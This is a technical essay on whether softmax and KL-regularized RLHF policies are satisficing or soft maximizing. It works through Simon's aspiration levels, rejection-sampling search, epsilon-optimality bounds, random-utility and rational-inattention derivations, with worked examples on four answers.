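# Do Softmax and KL-Regularized Policies Satisfice, or Maximize Softly?

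## The two decision rules and the question between them

A softmax policy chooses at random, giving options with higher rewards a higher probability. It picks the best option often, the second best less often, and occasionally a bad one. Pitis (2026) notes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, use it as their default model of inexact choice. A more general version starts from an existing distribution over options and reweights it by reward. In theory, chatbot training aims for a policy of this form.

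Some theorists of bounded rationality call such a policy satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for stopping at an option that is good enough, because the policy regularly accepts less than the best. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, apply the word to whatever option their version of the rule accepts. An appendix to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) goes further and concludes that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality, another name for softmax choice, are "in fact equivalent". Critics reply that a softmax policy is a soft maximizer, because it has no threshold for "good enough" and favours every higher reward over every lower one. The dispute is partly about a word, but satisficing and the softmax formula each describe a definite procedure.

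### Simon's house seller

In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed to replace "economic man", the agent of standard economic theory, with a chooser that has the knowledge and computing capacity of a real organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes economic man as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve whatever optimization problem results.

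Simon's main simplification is to let the payoff take only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, whereas standard theory puts every outcome on a fine scale of utility. (He adds a third value for games that can end in a draw.) In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any offer of at least that much has a payoff of 1 and any lower offer has a payoff of 0. Simon calls this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

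Simon himself raised the obvious objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. He had two replies. Offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he never has both offers to choose between. Or the seller's true utility may climb steeply and then flatten out, in which case a function with a single step approximates it decently. Both replies allow that more money is better, but explain why a workable rule can ignore the difference.

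In the second part of the procedure, search, Simon's chooser looks at alternatives in sequence and takes the first satisfactory one, without checking whether a later one would be better. A chess player who finds a forced mate, for example, generally plays it without looking for another. Simon compared this to the difference in linear programming between finding a plan that meets certain requirements and finding the best such plan. In two middle-game chess positions he worked through, sixteen moves of play allowed about 10^24 legal variations, but searching for a merely good move left him fewer than 100 lines to examine.

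The aspiration level also changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find, which makes it likely that an option will eventually qualify. In an appendix, Simon showed that a perfectly informed seller should set his acceptance price each day at the amount he can expect to get by holding out. Calculating that amount requires virtually complete knowledge of how future offers will be distributed. Simon thought the ordinary seller instead starts high, watches what offers come in, and adjusts his price until he receives an offer he accepts.

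The 1955 article does not use the word "satisficing", but later definitions of the term stay close to its account. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in their survey *Satisficing*, identify the same two elements, an adjustable aspiration level and search, and add that a satisficer does not optimize. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard definition for reinforcement learning, in which the learner explores until it finds an action whose value exceeds the aspiration level, then stops searching and keeps choosing that action. According to Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a maximizer aims for a single best option, and not having reached it yet does not affect how it values its options. A satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently once it is inside that range.

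*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) traces an older, still unresolved dispute about satisficing back to Simon's proposal. On one view, a satisficer acts optimally given limited time and computation, while on the other, optimization is the wrong concept altogether. People who hold the first view will naturally call softmax policies satisficing too, because those policies are optimal in the same qualified sense.

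### The exponential tilt

The reward r(a) is a number that scores option a. A policy π is a probability distribution over the options, so π(a) is the chance of choosing a. The reference policy π0 is the starting distribution, before any adjustment for reward. For a chatbot, an option is a whole answer to a prompt, and the reference policy is often the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers.

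The exponential tilt multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales, so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

π(a) = π0(a) · exp(β·r(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of π0(b) · exp(β·r(b)) over all options b.

The constant β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the tilt favours reward. At β = 0 the exponential is 1 everywhere, so the tilt leaves the reference policy unchanged. As β grows, probability concentrates on the highest-reward option among those the reference policy can produce. If the reference policy π0 is uniform, it cancels out of the formula, leaving the ordinary softmax (Boltzmann) policy.

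A second quantity measures how far a policy has moved from its reference. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is, in the definition that *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses,

KL(π‖π0) = the sum over all a of π(a) · log(π(a)/π0(a)).

The KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. Because it averages over the new policy's choices rather than the reference policy's, it stays finite if the new policy drops an option but becomes infinite if the new policy chooses something the reference policy never produces. So the tilt can only change how often the reference policy's existing answers appear.

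Now take the expected reward and charge the policy for every nat of departure from its reference:

J(π) = (expected reward under π) − (1/β) · KL(π‖π0).

The exponential tilt is the exact and only maximizer of J. *EXACT* (2026) includes a short proof, built on a result of Rafailov and colleagues from 2023. Treat each probability π(a) as a variable and use a Lagrange multiplier λ to hold their sum at 1. At the maximum the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero, so

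r(a) − (1/β) · (log(π(a)/π0(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Only r(a) and the logarithm vary between options, so log(π(a)/π0(a)) equals β·r(a) plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the tilt, with the constant becoming 1/Z. Since the KL divergence is strictly convex, the tilt is the only policy that maximizes J. This doesn't yet show that it maximizes reward, because J also includes the penalty.

This objective is the standard one in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training raises the score of the assistant's answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is there because a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *KL-Regularized RLHF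 with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) names InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as a product of this objective. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness instead of human preference. Because many algorithms in use optimize a surrogate that only approximates J, as the same paper notes, a trained chatbot is at best an approximate tilt of the model it came from.

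Here β is always the inverse temperature, as it is for Pitis and in *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), an economics paper that derives the same formula by penalizing an agent's use of information. Papers on language models mostly use β for the KL coefficient, the penalty per nat, which is 1/β in the present notation. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), for instance, a large β means a weak tilt that stays near the reference policy. Ortega and colleagues write α for the inverse temperature, and *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses γ for the trade-off. An inverse temperature of 0.5 is a KL coefficient of 2. In the example below, a reader who took 0.5 for the coefficient would expect the policy to give the best answer about 95 percent of the time instead of 38 percent.

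### Four answers

Suppose a model can give four answers to a question. Answer A is worthless, with reward 0. Answers B, C and D have rewards 5, 8 and 10. The reference policy favours the worse answers, giving A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so its mean reward is 3.2.

Tilting this policy at β = 0.5 multiplies the four probabilities by exp(0), exp(2.5), exp(4) and exp(5), which are 1, 12.2, 54.6 and 148.4. The products are 0.50, 3.65, 8.19 and 7.42, which sum to about 19.8. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.03, 0.18, 0.41 and 0.38. The mean reward rises to 8.0.

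The rival rule is a threshold satisficer with aspiration level τ = 5. It draws an answer from the reference policy, accepts it if the reward is at least 5, and otherwise draws again. Each draw has probability 0.5 of producing something acceptable; call this probability p. For the search to end with answer C on the third draw, say, the first two draws must both fail and the third must be C, which has probability (1 − p)² · π0(C). Summing over every draw on which the search might end gives

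π0(C) · (1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = π0(C)/p = 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

The same sum works for any acceptable answer, while A has probability zero. The ratio π0(a)/p is the probability of a under the reference policy given that a is acceptable. So the satisficer is the reference policy conditioned on the acceptable options. Here its probabilities are 0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its mean reward is 6.4. Ortega and colleagues analyse the same kind of process, drawing repeatedly until an option falls in a target set, and note that the number of draws follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, which is two here.

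This argument depends on the draws being independent. A failure doesn't affect the next draw, so the search never changes the relative odds of the acceptable answers. Crossing off rejected answers along the way would shorten the search without changing those odds, since it only removes unacceptable answers. The result would not hold if answers were inspected in a fixed order, or if the aspiration level fell after a few failures, as Simon's does. The threshold satisficer is a simplified version of Simon's chooser, with a fixed aspiration level and a random order. The quantilizer is a similar rule that samples from a top fraction of the reference policy. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) also classes it as a form of satisficing.

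The two policies' probabilities look fairly similar. Both mostly avoid A, and both often give an answer other than the best. The density ratio, π(a)/π0(a), is more revealing because it divides out each answer's initial probability and leaves the effect of reward.

| Answer | Reward | Reference policy | Tilt (β = 0.5) | Tilt's density ratio | Satisficer (τ = 5) | Satisficer's density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
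| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mean reward | | 3.2 | 8.0 | | 6.4 | |

The satisficer doubles the frequency of each acceptable answer (B, C and D). The tilt makes D seven and a half times as frequent as before and C nearly three times as frequent, but it makes B rarer, even though B is acceptable. The satisficer also scores lower than the tilt on J, the objective from which the tilt is derived. The tilt is 1.01 nats from the reference policy and scores about 8.0 − 2 × 1.01, or 5.97. The satisficer is closer, at 0.69 nats, but its reward is lower, so it scores 5.01. A policy that always gave D would get the full reward of 10 but would be 3.0 nats from the reference policy, so it would score 4.01.

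These numbers support two objections to calling the tilt satisficing. The first is that it has no aspiration level. Its formula contains a reference policy, a reward and an inverse temperature, and none of them marks a reward that is good enough. The inverse temperature comes closest, but it only sets how fast the density ratio grows with reward. At β = 0.5, two extra points of reward multiply the ratio by 2.7 anywhere on the scale, whether they lift an answer from 3 to 5 or from 8 to 10. The tilt therefore fails the criterion of Shinriki and colleagues, that an agent's behaviour changes once it has reached the acceptable range, because it has no such range.

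The second charge is that its density ratio rises with every increase in reward. Pitis derives the softmax policy from axioms that include a similar condition, which is that a better action must have a strictly higher probability than a worse one. He calls this a minimal condition of rationality. His softmax has no reference policy. When there is one, the condition applies to the density ratios instead of the probabilities, so the tilt can give D slightly less often than C and still favour D. The threshold satisficer is designed to violate this condition, as is Simon's two-valued payoff, which does not distinguish 10 from 8.

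The second charge is weaker than it looks, at least on its own. When several bids exceed his acceptance price on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest, so he also favours higher rewards among acceptable ones. But he does not turn down an acceptable bid in the hope of a better one tomorrow. The first charge is harder to answer. The seller has a price at which he stops looking, and the tilt has no equivalent, unless there is a search with its own stopping rule behind its random choice.

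## Softmax choice as a search that stops

One search with a stopping rule produces the exponential tilt exactly, and it makes the best case for calling the tilt satisficing. Ortega and colleagues motivate it with the problem of finding the longest straw. In a small bundle, a person can measure every straw. In a huge, disordered pile that is impractical, and there is no obviously better method than pulling out straws at random until one is long enough. Their algorithm works this way, except that it randomly sets what counts as long enough.

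### The algorithm and its output

The chooser needs the reference policy π0, the inverse temperature β and a number U*, which Ortega and colleagues call an aspiration level. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw an option a from the reference policy.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u is at most exp(β·(r(a) − U*)), choose a and stop. Otherwise start again.

If U* is the highest reward on offer, the best option always passes, because exp(0) is 1. For any other option, the probability of passing is multiplied by a constant factor for each point its reward falls below U* (0.61 at β = 0.5). The chooser takes the first option that passes, which Ortega and colleagues call the satisficing option. Statisticians call this method rejection sampling.

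The proof that this yields the tilt resembles the argument for the threshold satisficer. In any one round, the search ends with option a with probability π0(a) · exp(β·(r(a) − U*)). Summing over all options gives the probability p that the round ends the search at all, which is Z · exp(−β·U*), where Z is the tilt's normalizing sum. Since the rounds are independent, the probability that the search eventually ends with a is

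π0(a) · exp(β·(r(a) − U*)) / p = π0(a) · exp(β·r(a)) / Z.

The factor exp(−β·U*) appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves the tilt.

For the four answers, with β = 0.5 and U* = 10, the numbers are as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Chance of drawing it | Chance that it then passes | Product | Share of final choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
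| B | 5 | 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| C | 8 | 0.15 | 0.368 | 0.055 | 0.41 |
| D | 10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.38 |

The products sum to 0.133, so a choice takes about 7.5 draws on average (1/0.133), compared with two for the threshold satisficer with an aspiration level of 5.

The proof requires the chooser to put rejected options back, so an option that fails once may pass the next time, unlike in the threshold satisficer's search. Ortega and colleagues describe the draws as "without replacement", although their pseudocode draws from the same distribution every time. The difference is negligible in a short search over a million options, but with four answers, crossing off each rejected one would raise D's share from 0.38 to 0.67.

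### A million options

Ortega and colleagues tested the algorithm on one million options. They spaced as many numbers evenly between 0 and 1, squared them to get utilities, and assigned these to the options at random. The reference policy was uniform and U* was 1. They recorded 300 choices at each inverse temperature. As the inverse temperature rose, mean utility increased by less and less, while the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to the inverse temperature.

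For these utilities, the formula for p gives about 100 inspections per choice at an inverse temperature of 50, and the mean utility is about 0.98. A conventional maximizer would inspect all million options. Choosing from a billion options with the same distribution of utilities would also take about 100 inspections, because p depends only on how much of the reference policy's probability falls on each level of utility.

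The search saves draws here because good options are common: about one option in a hundred in this set has a utility above 0.98. The search is slow when good options are rare. Braun and Ortega (2014) show in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality and ε-Optimality* that if U* equals the highest reward, the mean number of draws approaches 1/π0(best) as the inverse temperature grows, where π0(best) is the reference probability of the best option. This limit is 20 for the four answers and a million for a single good option among a million equally likely ones.

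### Checking one option at a time

The algorithm never compares two options, and this supports the satisficing reading more than its speed does. Ortega and colleagues argue from logic that calling an option the best means that no other option has a higher utility, so establishing it generally requires inspecting them all. Whether an option is good enough depends on that option alone, so a chooser can test it immediately and forget the result if the option fails.

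Many workers can therefore test options at the same time and return any that pass. Parallel work also speeds up an exhaustive search, but together the workers must still inspect every option. Random order also protects against an adversary, who could put all the good options at the end if they knew the order of inspection.

The algorithm also appears to have both elements of satisficing that Artinger and colleagues identify, since it searches and its stopping rule uses U* as an aspiration level.

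The logical argument has a gap, however. Testing a single option requires knowing U*, and therefore knowing that nothing in the whole set is worth more, and a maximizer can use that knowledge too. A chooser who knows that the best available reward is exactly 10 could draw until she saw a 10, which would take 20 draws on average, and she would be a maximizer by any definition. The chess player in Simon's article who stops at a forced mate is in a similar position, since no result in chess is better than a win.

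The lottery has one advantage over her method, which is that it still works when the ceiling is set too high. If she wrongly believed that some answer was worth 12, she would search for it forever. With U* = 12, the algorithm still returns the tilt but takes longer. Each extra point of U* multiplies the mean number of draws by exp(β), so at β = 0.5, raising U* by two points increases the mean from 7.5 to about 20.

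### The random bar

The acceptance rule can be rewritten so that it looks like a threshold. Taking logarithms of both sides of u ≤ exp(β·(r − U*)) and rearranging gives

r ≥ U* − E/β, where E = −log u.

When u is uniform between 0 and 1, E has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chooser therefore accepts an option if its reward reaches a random bar, which equals U* minus a random amount that averages 1/β. In the running example that amount averages 2, so the bar averages 8. The bar is between 8 and 10, where only D can pass, in 63 percent of rounds, between 5 and 8 in 29 percent, and between 0 and 5 in 8 percent. In less than 1 percent of rounds it is below 0, and even the worthless answer A can pass.

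In this form the tilt seems to have the aspiration level that its formula lacks. Economists already study satisficers with random thresholds. In *Satisficing with a variable threshold*, Kovach and Ülkü (2020) model a decision maker who draws a threshold at random, goes through a menu in list order, and takes the first alternative that is at least as good as the threshold, or abstains if there is none. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), the variation is between people, who each have their own aspiration threshold and order of considering the alternatives. Both kinds of satisficer look random to an observer who sees only the choices.

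In both models, though, the chooser keeps one threshold for the whole search, whereas the tilt requires a new threshold for every candidate. If the chooser drew her threshold from the same distribution but kept it until she made a choice, as Kovach and Ülkü's decision maker does, she would choose D 71 percent of the time instead of 38 percent. A high threshold would make her wait for D, but a chooser who redraws it will often accept B or C when one of them happens to meet a low threshold.

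| Search rule | Mean draws | Share of D | Mean reward | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar fixed at 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| Bar fixed at 8 | 5 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 1.61 |
| Random bar, redrawn for each candidate (the tilt) | 7.5 | 0.38 | 8.0 | 1.01 |
| Random bar, drawn once and kept | 14.2 | 0.71 | 9.3 | 1.89 |

The tilt is hard to defend as a way to save effort, because a bar fixed at 8 yields a higher mean reward from fewer draws than the tilt's random bar, which also averages 8. This fits a common finding from the theory of optimal search, reported by Artinger and colleagues, that an optimal agent searches until an alternative meets a fixed threshold. So if inspections are the scarce resource, a fixed threshold is a good policy, and randomizing it wastes effort. The tilt is optimal when the penalty is KL divergence from the reference policy, and by that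 measure it stays much closer to the reference than the rule with a bar fixed at 8 does.

The two costs are related. The definitions of p and Z imply that, for the tilt,

log(mean number of draws) = KL(π‖π0) + β · (U* − mean reward).

In the example, the left side is log 7.5, or about 2.0. The KL divergence accounts for half of this and the average shortfall from U* for the other half. Ortega and colleagues derive a decomposition of the same form. They define the complexity of a decision as proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws, and split it into an average over the individual options plus a KL term. For a fixed threshold, the logarithm of the mean number of draws equals the KL divergence, with no extra term (0.69 for a mean of 2 draws, 1.61 for a mean of 5). The tilt's search takes longer than its KL divergence from the reference policy alone would imply, because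 it often rejects answers that it could accept in another round.

### Whether the bar is an aspiration

A moving bar doesn't by itself rule out satisficing, since the aspiration level of Simon's chooser moves too. But his level responds to experience, while the tilt's bar moves independently of past results. After fifty failures the bar is on average as high as it was at the start, and the chooser may reject an answer worth 8 and accept the same answer a moment later, having learned nothing in between.

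The existence of a threshold form also doesn't prove much. Any acceptance rule that passes better options more often, even a very steep one, can be rewritten as a random bar by letting the chance that the bar lies at or below a given reward equal the chance that an option with that reward passes. At an inverse temperature of 10, the bar in the example averages 9.9 and the chooser picks D almost every time. If a random bar were enough for satisficing, this near-perfect maximizer would satisfice too.

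The most serious difficulty comes from a theorem in Ortega and colleagues' paper. For a positive inverse temperature, the theorem guarantees that the algorithm samples from the tilt if U* is at least as high as the maximum utility, and they write that a smaller value is "not permitted". No option can pass with a probability above 1, so with a lower U*, every option whose utility exceeds it would pass with probability 1 and the output would no longer be the tilt. Ortega and colleagues usually set U* to the highest utility attainable in principle.

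The algorithm requires the chooser to set U* at or above the top of the range, which is an odd restriction on an aspiration level. Simon's seller may regard $15,000 as acceptable whether or not someone would have paid $25,000. Shinriki and colleagues summarize Simon's idea as behaviour organized around an aspiration level "rather than an optimum", but U* in this algorithm is the optimum or an overestimate of it.

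The same restriction applies to models with random thresholds. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) treats a satisficing threshold as common to all decision makers, and notes that one of the model's conditions still holds for a random threshold if its distribution does not depend on the menu. If the chooser sets U* to the best reward on offer, her threshold does depend on the menu, and adding an answer worth 12 would raise it by two points. She can avoid this by choosing a ceiling in advance that is high enough for any menu, but her search will then take longer.

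A further problem is that changing U* within the permitted range has no effect on what the chooser picks, because U* cancels in the proof. If she raises it from 10 to 12, the average bar rises from 8 to 10 and the search takes longer, but each option keeps the same probability of being chosen. By contrast, a seller who raised his acceptance price would refuse some bids he used to take, and his sale prices would change. The average bar cannot be the tilt's real aspiration level either, since it could be 8, 10 or anything higher for the same policy. β does affect the choice, because it controls how quickly an option's chance of passing falls as its reward drops.

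The algorithm therefore shows only that a chooser can produce tilt-distributed choices by a search that stops early and never ranks the options. Such a search has much in common with Simon's procedure, but Ortega and colleagues say only that the equations "can be interpreted as" a stochastic satisficing procedure. The same probabilities can also come from a calculation that scores every option, as in the running example, where computing Z required all four rewards, so we can't tell from the policy alone whether a chooser searched or calculated.

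### Close to the best on average

Braun and Ortega connect the tilt to "good enough" in another way, through ε-optimality. In their account, an ε-optimal decision maker is satisfied with any action whose expected utility is within ε of the best. They call this one of the simplest approaches to bounded rationality that ignore the details of how people decide. Its weakness is that modellers usually pick ε arbitrarily, so Braun and Ortega want to derive it from the inverse temperature.

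Their main theorem says that the tilt's mean reward falls short of the maximum reward r_max by at most

ε = −(1/β) · log π0(best).

The proof is short. Substituting the tilt into the objective J (mean reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence) gives the value (1/β) · log Z. The KL divergence is never negative, so the mean reward is at least (1/β) · log Z. Now Z is a sum of positive terms, one of which belongs to the best option, so Z is at least π0(best) · exp(β·r_max). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives

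mean reward ≥ r_max + (1/β) · log π0(best).

The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the last term is the largest possible shortfall. It shrinks as β grows and is larger when the best option is rare under the reference policy. For the four answers, π0(best) is 0.05 and the bound is 2 × log 20, or 6.0, while the actual shortfall is 2.0. The bound is loose because the proof discards the KL divergence and all but one term of Z. The discarded terms matter here because C contributes more to Z than D does.

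With M equally likely options, the bound becomes (log M)/β, so the average utility of the choices is within ε of the optimum once β is at least (log M)/ε. Braun and Ortega conclude that under this condition "any decision taken yields a utility within epsilon of the optimum". Read literally, this is false, because at any finite β the tilted policy still gives some probability to every option that the reference policy can produce, including any that fall more than ε short of the optimum.

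The tilt's mean reward can be within ε of the maximum even when some of its choices fall short by more than ε. Suppose the four answers are equally likely under the reference policy and ε is 1. The required β is then log 4, about 1.39. The tilt chooses D about 94 percent of the time, and its mean reward is 0.12 below the maximum, well within the bound. But in about 6 percent of choices it picks C or something worse, which is at least 2 points below the best. The same thing happens in the original example, where the bound is 6.0 and the tilt picks A, which is 10 points short, about one time in forty.

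The guarantee for individual choices is probabilistic. By the same reasoning about Z, the chance that a single choice falls short by more than ε is at most exp(−β·ε)/π0(best). With four equally likely answers and ε = 1, this bound falls below 1 percent when β exceeds about 6.0, more than four times the value in the corollary. The threshold satisficer, by contrast, reaches its aspiration level with every choice.

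Braun and Ortega also prove a tighter bound for equally likely options whose rewards all differ by at least one point. The mean shortfall is then at most exp(−β) times the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. At β = 5, with the four answers equally likely, the bound is 0.07, compared with 0.28 from the general theorem. As with the general theorem, they describe the result as covering "any decision made", but the proof covers only the mean.

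Even with the wording corrected, the theorem is weak evidence that the tilt satisfices, because a perfect maximizer is also ε-optimal for every ε. Unlike a maximizer, a satisficer would be indifferent among the actions within ε of the best, and the tilt is not.

ε-optimality also measures everything from the best available option, and another of Braun and Ortega's theorems shows how closely the tilt follows it. An opponent sees the chooser's policy, deletes any options he likes, and leaves her to choose among the rest with rescaled probabilities. A maximizer who had put all her probability on D would have nothing left if he deleted D. The tilt's mean reward stays within a similar bound of the best surviving option. If D disappears from the running example, the tilt chooses C about two-thirds of the time and averages 6.8, which is 1.2 below the new maximum of 8, where the theorem allows 3.8.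 This is a useful kind of robustness, but the standard of success has moved down from 10 to 8 with the best remaining answer. Simon's seller would not lower his acceptance price merely because the highest bidder had dropped out.

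## Softmax choice as maximization with errors or costs

Two other derivations produce the same formula without any search. In one, the chooser tries to pick the highest reward but misjudges what the options are worth. In the other, she judges them correctly and exactly maximizes reward minus a penalty for information. Both support the view that the tilt is a soft maximizer.

### Misjudged rewards

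Suppose a chooser gives each option a the score

β·r(a) + log π0(a) + G(a)

and takes the option with the highest score. G(a) is random noise, drawn separately for each option from the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−exp(−x)).

To find how often option a wins, write w(a) for π0(a)·exp(β·r(a)), its weight in the tilt before rescaling. The score of a is at most x with probability exp(−w(a)·e^(−x)), and differentiating this gives the density of its score at x. Option a wins with score x if every other score is lower. The noise terms are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and the weights in the exponents add up to Z. The chance that a wins is therefore

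∫ w(a)·e^(−x) · exp(−Z·e^(−x)) dx = w(a)/Z,

which is the tilt. (Substituting t = e^(−x) turns the integral into a standard exponential one.)

Dividing the score by β puts the noise in units of reward. The noise then has a standard deviation of 1.28/β, or about 2.6 points at β = 0.5, which is larger than the two-point gap between answers C and D.

The term log π0(a) complicates the idea that the chooser only makes mistakes about reward. In units of reward, it is a fixed penalty of 1.4 points for A, 2.4 for B, 3.8 for C and 6.0 for D. With these penalties but no noise, the chooser would pick C, which scores 4.2 against 4.0 for D. So she is a noisy maximizer of reward plus familiarity.

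Another version of the story replaces the handicaps with copies of each answer. A chooser has 100 drafts, of which 50 are copies of A, 30 of B, 15 of C and 5 of D. She reads them all, estimates the reward of each with an independent Gumbel error, and takes the draft that looks best. Each copy of an answer is another chance to overrate it, and by the same integral her choice probabilities are exactly the tilt. Without errors, she would always pick D. Unlike the rejection-sampling chooser, she inspects and compares all the drafts, but the two choose with the same probabilities.

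### Random utility and the noisily rational human

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modeled choice as adding normally distributed noise to each option's value and picking the largest total. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce instead based his theory on the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with showing that Gumbel noise makes the two theories equivalent. Yellott then proves that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed noise makes them equivalent when people choose among three options as well as between two.

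Yellott also gives a reason to use Gumbel noise. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should be the same both times. Within Thurstone's theory, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. In the drafts example, Gumbel noise would give the same probabilities for a pile of 1,000 as for a pile of 100 in the same proportions. With normal errors, the chance of choosing one of the better drafts would be higher with the bigger pile.

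Economists took up the model under the name "random utility". McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces his work on it to Luce, to Jacob Marschak, and to a practical problem about the selection of highway routes. Economists often interpret the noise as influences on a person's choice that the researcher can't observe. For example, a traveller may take the slower bus because a friend is on board. On this interpretation, she maximizes without error, and her choice looks random only to someone who doesn't know about the friend.

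*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the model to games. The players choose strategies by relative expected utility, with errors, and expect the other players to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, the players' choice probabilities are consistent with one another. The possibility of error can change which action is best. In one of the paper's games, a player who takes a certain action loses 15 points if the opponent makes a particular move and at most 1 point otherwise, so even a modest chance of that move makes the action unattractive. With Gumbel noise, as the errors shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every player maximizes exactly.

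AI researchers use the same model to describe a "noisily rational" human. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain a person's behaviour. If researchers assumed perfect maximization, a single slip would force them to conclude that the person preferred the worse option. If they assume softmax choice, they can treat the slip as an error, which is less likely the more reward it loses. Pitis lists maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning among the methods built on this assumption, along with the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to interpret people's comparisons of answers. At β = 0.5, a Bradley–Terry annotator who compares C with D prefers D 73 percent of the time. With normal noise of the same standard deviation, they would do so 71 percent of the time, so pairwise comparisons are poor evidence for Gumbel noise in particular.

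The chooser in these models has no notion of good enough. When the annotator picks C, she either failed to get what she wanted or wanted something the researcher could not see. The error reading is weakest in its assumption that the noise follows a Gumbel distribution. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, write that there is no clear economic or psychological justification for this particular distribution. Pitis suggests that repeated maximization over noisy estimates may produce roughly Gumbel errors, but only under conditions that still need justification.

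### Paying for information

On the cost reading, the chooser maximizes J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, without error, so her policy is the tilt. The policy is random because always choosing the best option would raise the KL penalty more than the expected reward.

Matějka and McKay explain where such a cost could come from. Their decision maker does not know the payoffs of her options but can investigate them before choosing. A firm, for example, decides how long to interview job candidates and what to ask. She can choose any investigation, at a cost of λ for each unit by which she expects it to reduce her uncertainty, measured as entropy. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost as proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions she must ask. She then takes the option with the highest expected payoff given what she has learned.

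Their main theorem is that her best strategy chooses option i, when the true payoffs are v, with probability

P(i) = P0(i)·exp(v(i)/λ) / (the sum of P0(j)·exp(v(j)/λ) over all options j).

This is the exponential tilt, with 1/λ as the inverse temperature. The randomness comes from what she happens to learn, and she never acts against her beliefs.

P0 takes the place of the reference policy, but the decision maker does not start with it. P0(i) is how often she chooses option i on average over the payoffs she thinks possible, so it is part of her optimal strategy. Matějka and McKay illustrate this with a traveller who knows how long the train takes but not whether the red or the blue bus is fast. If the train is worth at least as much as a fast bus, she takes the train without gathering any information about the buses. If she knows that both buses always run at the same speed, she can ignore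 one. An ordinary softmax policy with a uniform reference would treat them as two separate options.

The agent in this model therefore maximizes twice, once in choosing what to investigate and once in choosing an option, and neither choice uses a payoff threshold. Like a satisficer, the traveller stops asking questions before she knows everything, but she stops when more information would cost more than it is worth to her.

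The error and cost readings also overlap for choice rules other than softmax. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given set of prior beliefs, a suitable information cost can reproduce the choice probabilities of any model that adds random noise to utility. The two readings can predict different choices when beliefs or menus change. For instance, Matějka and McKay show that adding an option can make their decision maker more likely to choose an existing option, which no random utility model allows.

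Pitis reads the extra term in J as a benefit. With a uniform reference policy over M options, the KL divergence is log M minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence is the same, up to a constant, as adding a bonus for entropy. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose an action instead of having someone impose it. If the four answers were equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal value at β = 0.5 would be 7.98 with the penalty and 10.75 with the bonus. The policy is the same in both cases, although the first value is below the best available reward and the second is above it. In RLHF the term is a safeguard whose weight the developers set, and it does not measure any effort by the chatbot.

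### An interrupted maximizer

Ortega and colleagues reject the simplest version of the cost reading, in which an agent weighs the benefit of a better choice against the cost of finding it. Suppose the agent finds it too hard to maximize utility U, so it maximizes U − C instead, where C is the cost of evaluating each policy. Since U − C is another utility function, the agent must again maximize perfectly, which has its own costs. Including those costs creates a third problem, and so on. They add that each new problem is typically harder than the one before. In the running example, a plain maximizer compares four numbers, while an agent that maximizes J must find the best of all the probability distributions over four answers.

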